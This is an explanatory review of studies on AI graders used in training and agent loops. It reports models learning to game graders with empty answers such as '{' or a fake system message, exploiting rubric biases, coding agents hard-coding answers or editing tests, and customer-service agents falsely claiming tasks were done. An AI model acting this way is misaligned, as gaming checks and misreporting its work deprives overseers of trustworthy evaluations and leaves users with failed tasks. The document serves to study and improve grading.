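The author model will probably exploit "{" before "Thought process:", because "{" earns about three times as many rewards and each reward makes the pattern more common. Someone who audited only the grader would list "Thought process:" as the worse flaw.

To test this, the researchers trained a small author model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used seven graders and 14 patterns of empty answer, such as random characters, the word "True", a fake system message and a bare claim that the answer is correct. A grader's verdict was the only reward, though a hidden program also checked whether the answers were right.

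On its own, the author model produced these patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 responses to candidate problems. So before the main training, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, with some replaced by empty answers. They made three versions and rotated the rates, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This let them vary how often the model produced a pattern without changing how often a grader accepted it.

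The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited if wrong answers that followed it and fooled the grader rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by its frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs and was the model's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

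False-positive rates are still informative. Lyu and colleagues measured how well exposure and the false-positive rate each separate exploited patterns from all the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across the 24 runs with their four main graders, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate alone scored 0.937. A pattern that the grader nearly always rejects won't take over, so an audit of the grader can rule out many patterns, but it is worse at predicting which of the remaining errors will be exploited.

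Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In a fitted rule, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, so an exposure of 3.5 gives step 80 or a little earlier.

The figures in the worked example are close to those from two later runs, in which the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% of the examples in total. Four other runs had a similar design with different pairs. In all six, the researchers chose the pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher frequency or the higher false-positive rate. The pattern with the higher exposure took over every time, sooner than the rule predicted but within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

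In both runs with "{" and "Thought process:", "{" took over at step 40. "Thought process:" followed at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and eventually replaced it. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. Once most of those are "{", which the grader accepts about 69% of the time, a pattern that it accepts 86% of the time does better than average. Exposure determines which pattern gets started, but a pattern with a higher false-positive rate can replace it later if the author model is still producing that pattern.

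### Why hard problems matter

All 12 cases of exploitation were on hard problems, which the original author model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There were none on the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), explains much of this. The author model writes eight answers to each problem, and the grader accepts or rejects each one. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If the grader accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets an *advantage* of

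√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

which determines how strongly training favours it. A single accepted answer out of eight has an advantage of about 2.5. When the grader accepts six of the eight, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. On a hard problem, honest attempts usually fail, so an accepted "{" may be the only answer in its group to earn anything.

In the first ten training steps, the graders that the model could fool accepted 19–23% of all answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. On easy problems, training can also make an exploit rarer. If the grader accepts 65% of all answers but only 61% of those that say "Thought process:", answers with that phrase do worse than average.

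The two groups of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the calculation shows a practical risk in using model graders on work the author model can't yet do well. Mistaken rewards have the most influence there because honest success is rare.

### High accuracy with different weak points

Lyu and colleagues also measured each grader's ordinary accuracy on 1,000 of the author model's own answers, half of them right and half wrong. One of the graders, R1-Distill-Verifier, is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other researchers had trained further for grading. The training raised its accuracy but also made it accept more empty answers. The table compares the two with xVerify, another model built for checking answers, on hard problems:

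| | Ordinary accuracy | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Its base model | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | 1 of 3 |
| xVerify | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% | 0 of 3 |

R1-Distill-Verifier and its base model graded the same three starting versions of the author model, so the difference in exploitation came from the graders. The more accurate grader was easier to exploit. xVerify was more accurate still, but the author model never exploited it on easy or hard problems, so greater accuracy doesn't always make a grader easier to exploit. Accuracy can't explain xVerify's resistance to exploitation either, because Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly higher ordinary accuracy (98.7%), and the author model learned to answer "{" in both two-pattern runs that used it.

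Average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test sample contains so few empty answers. If 19 responses in 174,760 follow one of the patterns, a grader that accepts all 19 loses about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. To find the weakness, developers have to submit such answers deliberately, as Lyu and colleagues did when they tested each pattern on 471 problems.

xVerify is also a counterexample to the idea that a good grader needs to write out its reasoning. It returned a one-word verdict, whereas R1-Distill-Verifier reasoned at length first. A grader that only has to compare an answer with a reference may gain little from reasoning and may talk itself into accepting something meaningless. A grader that has to judge how robust a code repository is has more to think about, which may be why putting the reasons first helped in Wahi's test.

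Newer graders have fewer weaknesses of this kind, but a single weakness is enough for exploitation. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted almost none of the 14 patterns, but it accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. If an author model answered "{" 4% of the time, the exposure would be about 8.7, far above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took over in the main runs. A related model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%. Its highest possible exposure was so low that the researchers didn't train against it.

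Fixing one known weakness gave less protection. In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern and left the grader's other errors alone. The author model exploited the grader in all four. When the rule blocked the pattern that had dominated before, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

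All of this evidence comes from one author model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, but no exploitation occurred in three control runs without planting. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which weakness an author model will find first than of how often a model finds one unaided. Zhao and colleagues reported a collapsed run in which exploitation occurred without planting, but that was only one run, and nobody measured its exposures beforehand. A larger author model might also invent patterns outside the 14.

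Exposure is also harder to use when the loop edits text instead of weights. During training, a pattern usually has to spread through many small updates, but in Wahi's contract system, one edit to the prompt put the stock vocabulary into every explanation at once. An audit of the original prompt might have found that the agent hardly ever wrote explanations with this vocabulary, and so assigned them a low exposure.

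### Known biases in a rubric grader

Empty answers are easy to recognise once somebody looks. A grader that scores open-ended work against a rubric can have subtler preferences, and it's difficult to prove that an author model is exploiting one, because there is no correct answer to compare with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a known preference to a grader. The reward was

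biased score = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where the clean score came from an ordinary model grader with a rubric, and b was 1 if a second model found a certain feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing and praise of the answer by its own author. The author model, Qwen3-4B, trained on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, which made eight combinations.

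In six of them, the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, blessings in instruction-following and the special layout in health answers, the model didn't exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time. This fits the idea of exposure, since a bonus has no effect on an author model that never receives it.

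Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature. The researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, with an odds ratio above 1 meaning that successful answers had it more often. On the instruction-following task, the favoured words had a ratio of 1.09, and exploitation began at step 116. The layout had a ratio of 0.86 and began at step 301, and self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and began at step 478. The health task showed the same order, with exploitation starting between steps 68 and 460. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the order makes sense because training that rewards good answers also spreads whatever features those answers share, and the bonus for a feature is easier to find once the feature is common.

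This makes some biases especially hard to catch with an agreement test. A grader that favours a feature common in good answers will mostly give extra credit to work that deserves a high score anyway. Its rankings will look sensible until the author model starts adding the feature to bad answers.

Exploitation of a bonus also spreads more slowly if the rewarded feature is hard to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the special layout 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. Use of the layout grew more slowly after exploitation began.

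The researchers then gave the trained models separate tests:

| Trained with | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | not listed |
| Bonus for blessings | not listed | 43.2 |

Every biased grader left the model worse at following instructions than it was before training. On health questions, two of the three biased graders still produced a small improvement, but less than the clean grader did. A model trained with a biased grader can therefore beat the starting model, which is the comparison developers are most likely to run, and still miss most of the improvement that training could have achieved.

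Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, showed less damage. The model trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained on the clean score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader rewarded some of the same patterns.

The experiment's bonus of 0.5 is very large, since an answer counted as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5. Few real graders would give half the marks for a blessing. The clean score was also a model's judgement and may have been biased. The separate tests are useful because they don't depend on the bonus or the clean score.

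### Judging research proposals

Developers can at least measure a grader's accuracy on mathematics answers and train it on its mistakes, but for work such as a research plan, they first have to decide whose judgement counts as correct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model shown two proposals for AI safety research can pick the one that experienced researchers preferred.

The researchers often disagreed. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their estimated agreement was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among scores that they felt strongly confident about after the discussion, and to 77% when only pairs of proposals at least two points apart were kept. The final test has 92 such pairs, so it covers the cases that people found clearest.

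The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the option the researchers preferred 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so greater general ability doesn't seem to have helped much with this task.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so even Fable 5 may be no better than chance. The test can't rank the models reliably, though it is fairly good evidence that none of them is close to 77%.

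Some of the errors may come from the criteria models apply. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A loop that used such a grader to refine a proposal would always be comparing drafts that answer the same question, so it could end up selecting plans that fit the question closely over plans worth carrying out.

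A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and asked about web search. More time and information might well improve the models' choices, but might also change the researchers' preferences, which are the test's only standard. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which would have worked.

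## Can the grader see whether the work succeeded?

A model grader can have a sensible rubric and few biases and still not know whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the *transcript*, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the *outcome*, the state of the world when it finished. An agent that books flights may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Fixed checks and model graders can each examine either one:

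| | Reads the transcript | Measures the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | Searches the agent's last message for the word "booked" | Looks up the reservation in the database |
| Model grader | Reads the conversation and judges whether the booking went through | Opens the booking site and looks for the reservation |

Many comparisons test a model that reads transcripts against a program that measures outcomes, so they can't show whether the kind of grader or the information it sees makes the difference. If access to the outcome matters most, a better rubric or a stronger model won't fix a grader that sees only the transcript, such as the one behind the goal command in Anthropic's Claude Code.

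### A sign-up page and three gates

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, began with a consumer website that an agent had spent six weeks trying to grow. The loop judged its own progress and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It counted new analysis as progress, so even an analysis describing the stagnation could pass.

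In a controlled experiment, the researchers had an agent edit a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to get as many sign-ups as possible. A simulator replaced real visitors and measured four features of the site: whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how much data it loaded, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. A formula turned these measurements into a probability of signing up, and the simulator counted the sign-ups in a fixed group of simulated visitors. It reused the same random numbers within each run, so any change in the count came from changes to the site. The agent ran on a separate network with no route to the simulator, which the researchers confirmed before every run.

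In each cycle the agent proposed a change and a gate decided whether to keep it. If the gate rejected the change, the system restored the previous version. The researchers compared three gates:

- *Own claim* accepted any change that the agent made and explained.
- *Strong grader* was a more capable model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, all the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions.
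- *Measured outcome* was a program that accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. It also told the agent the new count and the size of the change.

Each gate ran three times for six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| | Own claim | Strong grader | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no improvement | 56% | 44% | 0% |
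| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Highest number of sign-ups (average) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Sign-ups at the end (average) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. Because the agent always claimed an improvement, its claims couldn't help a gate distinguish good changes from bad ones. The share of useless or harmful proposals was the same under all three gates, so the final differences probably came mostly from which changes each gate kept.

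The percentages for the strong grader come from only 18 changes. The grader accepted four of the ten bad ones and five of the eight good ones. Picking nine of the 18 at random would include at least five good ones about a third of the time, so the experiment can't show that the strong grader did better than chance.

The outcome gate's success seems to have come more from its filtering than from the numbers it gave the agent. In three further runs, Park and Choi had the gate return only "accept" or "reject". The average final count was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback, though single runs varied from 92 to 130.

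### How one page got better and then worse

One run under the agent's own claim went as follows:

| Cycle | Change | Sign-ups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two early steps from the sign-up process | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a new headline and a clear button | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added text above the button about other people using the product | 98 |
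| 5 | Put an email box on the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | 91 |

The first changes fixed obvious problems, and standard marketing advice for those problems also worked in the simulator. The agent kept following standard advice after those problems were gone, and each addition reduced sign-ups. The gate recorded six improvements in a row. A gate that measured sign-ups would have rejected the last three changes and kept the count at 104.

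### What the strong grader was missing

The strong grader made similar mistakes. It accepted a styled banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, but the heavier page lost 23 sign-ups. It also rejected two rewrites for possibly broken links, though they would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups.

Park and Choi conclude that the grader failed because of its limited access, not its limited ability. They tested this with a control task in which anyone could tell from the page itself whether the agent had succeeded. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text, and every grader received this list. The strong grader made no wrong acceptances, and it accepted every change that met one more requirement. Half of the changes accepted on the agent's own claim still brought no improvement, because nothing checked the claim against the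 list.

The control shows that the strong grader could apply an explicit standard. But it changed the difficulty of the grading as well as the location of the evidence, since counting words and form fields is easier than predicting how visitors will react. The bad proposals were also milder. They left the score unchanged, whereas those in the main task had lowered it.

In the main task, the files contained everything that the simulator measured. The grader could work out the page's size and count its steps, but it wasn't given how much each feature affected sign-ups. With the simulator's formula, it could have calculated the result. It might also have learned these effects from past results, but its history contained only its own verdicts. Real visitors' reactions aren't in a site's files, so the grader of a real site would have to measure them or learn from earlier measurements.

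The experiment also doesn't show whether the grader needs to be code, because the only gate with access to the outcome was a fixed check. It didn't test a model grader that could read the sign-up counts.

### A measured outcome is still a proxy

The outcome gate has a zero error rate by definition, because it accepts only changes that raise the count the experiment uses to judge every gate. For the same reason, its count could never fall, much as Wahi's acceptance rule prevents a drop in the measured pass rate.

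That number can be the wrong goal. In one cycle the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, which added seven sign-ups. The outcome gate rewards such a change. The strong grader rejected it because it would only add unverified sign-ups, a sensible objection for a business that wants real customers, but the experiment counted this as one of the grader's three wrong rejections. The third change in the run above, which also removed a verification step, may have been no better.

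The size of the effects depends on the weights that the researchers gave the simulator, and they tested only one agent on one open-ended task. They defend the general premise with evidence from controlled experiments at real companies, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible had no effect or did harm. They also disclose that they changed their definition of a wrong acceptance. Their original plan counted an acceptance as wrong only if the change had exactly zero effect, which would have given all three gates an error rate of zero. The new definition is more sensible, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one.

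Real outcomes are also slow and noisy. Suppose that 5% of a site's visitors sign up and the company shows each version to 10,000 people. Each version gets about 500 sign-ups, and the difference between two equally good versions has a standard deviation of about 31 sign-ups. A gate that accepts any rise would accept a useless change about half the time and a real improvement from 5% to 5.1% only about 63% of the time. Park and Choi suggest that a gate could allow for this uncertainty before accepting a change. With the same number of visitors, a stricter gate would also reject more small improvements.

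### Cheating that a reader can see in the code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a study of programming agents, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with tests that the agent could read and edit. An agent could cheat by writing expected answers into its program or by altering the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A model grader read the problem and the finished program, then classified the program as a cheat, an honest attempt or a shortcut that worked only for some inputs.

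Several model graders did very well on the 145 problems with sound tests. On programs by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The hidden tests added little. The researchers had expected a cheating program to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one, but some honest programs did this too, because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including the hidden ones, and two of its three programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests.

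The evidence for the model graders is weaker than it appears. The paper reports 12 cheats in 308 programs, but its tables add up to 11, and only four of those were on problems with sound tests. People reviewed the programs that at least one method flagged and spot-checked the rest, so a cheat that every method missed would probably have counted as honest work.

Park and Choi argue that *EvilGenie* supports their view, because a reader can see a hard-coded answer in the program and needs no further access. That is a good explanation, but it also matters that hidden tests measure whether a program works, while the grader had to decide whether its author had cheated. Test results can't settle whether someone cheated, because an honest program can fail and a dishonest one can pass. Running software is still the better way to find out whether it works, and SpecBench's hidden tests were the better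 evidence about the fake compiler for that reason.

GPT-5's two misses also fit the idea that a grader's accuracy depends on what it can see. Both involved a problem with an incorrect test, which the agents had added special code to pass. GPT-5 had not seen the tests, so the special code could look like an honest mistake. However, Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which model graders did much worse on large software projects than on short contest problems. In a large project, the evidence may still be in the code but is harder to find.

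### False claims that graders believed

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that report success when the task has failed. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and telephone service, and a program checked whether each one left the system in the required state. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed to have finished, for instance by confirming a refund it had never issued.

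Advani tested five model graders with five prompts. One prompt showed the whole conversation, and the others hid the agent's last message, removed everything the agent had said, added a checklist or asked for a turn-by-turn review. Advani measured the chance that a grader would be more suspicious of a false success than of a real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message hidden. Advani also gave three of the graders the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and the best of them scored 0.63.

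Lack of access can't fully explain these results, because the transcripts included the agent's tool calls and their results. A careful reader with the list of expected actions could often have noticed that one was missing. Advani found that confident language raised the graders' ratings. Of two failed tasks, they rated the one that ended with a claim of success as more complete than the one that ended with an admission of failure.

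Simple text classifiers based on the frequency of words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks not used in their training. If each method sent 10% of conversations to a human reviewer, a classifier would catch 72% of the false successes and the best model grader 13%, though half of the classifier's alarms would be false. Advani had used phrases in the last message to label the false successes, which could have made them easier for the classifiers to detect. But in another test, a classifier that wasn't given the last message did almost as well as one given only that message.

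So the transcripts contained useful signs of failure that the graders missed. But the classifiers had an advantage, because they had trained on thousands of conversations with known outcomes, while the graders had only a prompt. Like the strong grader in the sign-up experiment, the graders had no record of which visible features had accompanied success before. That kind of knowledge can transfer poorly, since classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.7 or less.

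Advani also reports that the graders failed on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, where the best score was 0.54. That result is weak evidence about the graders' ability. All 200 attempts in the test had failed, half with a claim of success and half with an admission of failure, so even a perfect grader would judge every attempt incomplete and score 0.5. The customer-service result is more informative, but its graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

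Access to the outcome therefore explains the results in *EvilGenie* fairly well, but Advani's only in part. A grader also has to recognise which evidence matters. Access may also discourage false claims. Agents made them in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telephone-service tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only one setting allowed such checks, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

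### Letting a model grader inspect the result

Model graders that can inspect the finished work do better, but they still make many mistakes. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that only read the record with graders that could also search the web, query a database or open the edited document. Access raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed successes and false approvals.

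Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, separate the effect of access from that of learning what to check. Their grader chooses the checks, and a second model operates the computer to carry them out. The table gives agreement with the true outcome, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks:

| Grader | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Small Qwen model, recorded screenshots only (three methods) | 63–65% |
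| The same model with access to the live system | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with access to the live system | 68.1% |
| The small model with access, after training on true outcomes | 74.1% |

Access and training each added several points, while replacing the small model with GPT-5.4 added none. Size did matter at the low end, where an untrained model with about a billion parameters scored only 50.5%. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained grader searched for a single slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

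A program that can read the result directly may still be more accurate than a model grader. In *OpenComputer* (2026), fixed checks that read an application's state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model grader agreed on 95. The model could miss small errors on a crowded screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

But the final state doesn't always show whether the work succeeded. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test expected. An agent can also reach the expected state by breaking the rules. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found such violations in 27–78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. *GroundEval* (2026) argues that how an agent reaches an answer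 is part of the answer, so a true answer that relies on information the agent wasn't allowed to use should count as wrong. To detect these violations, a grader needs a record of what the agent did as well as the result.

*Agent World Model* (2026) gives a model grader both the transcript and the findings of a fixed check. Its evidence that combining them helps is a few selected cases, which can't show how often it does. In one, the database looked the same before and after the agent's work, so a fixed check alone would have failed the agent, but the transcript showed that it had succeeded. In another, the agent created a duplicate calendar event by mistake and added a session to the duplicate. Every step in the transcript appeared to work, and only the fixed check revealed that the original event had not changed.
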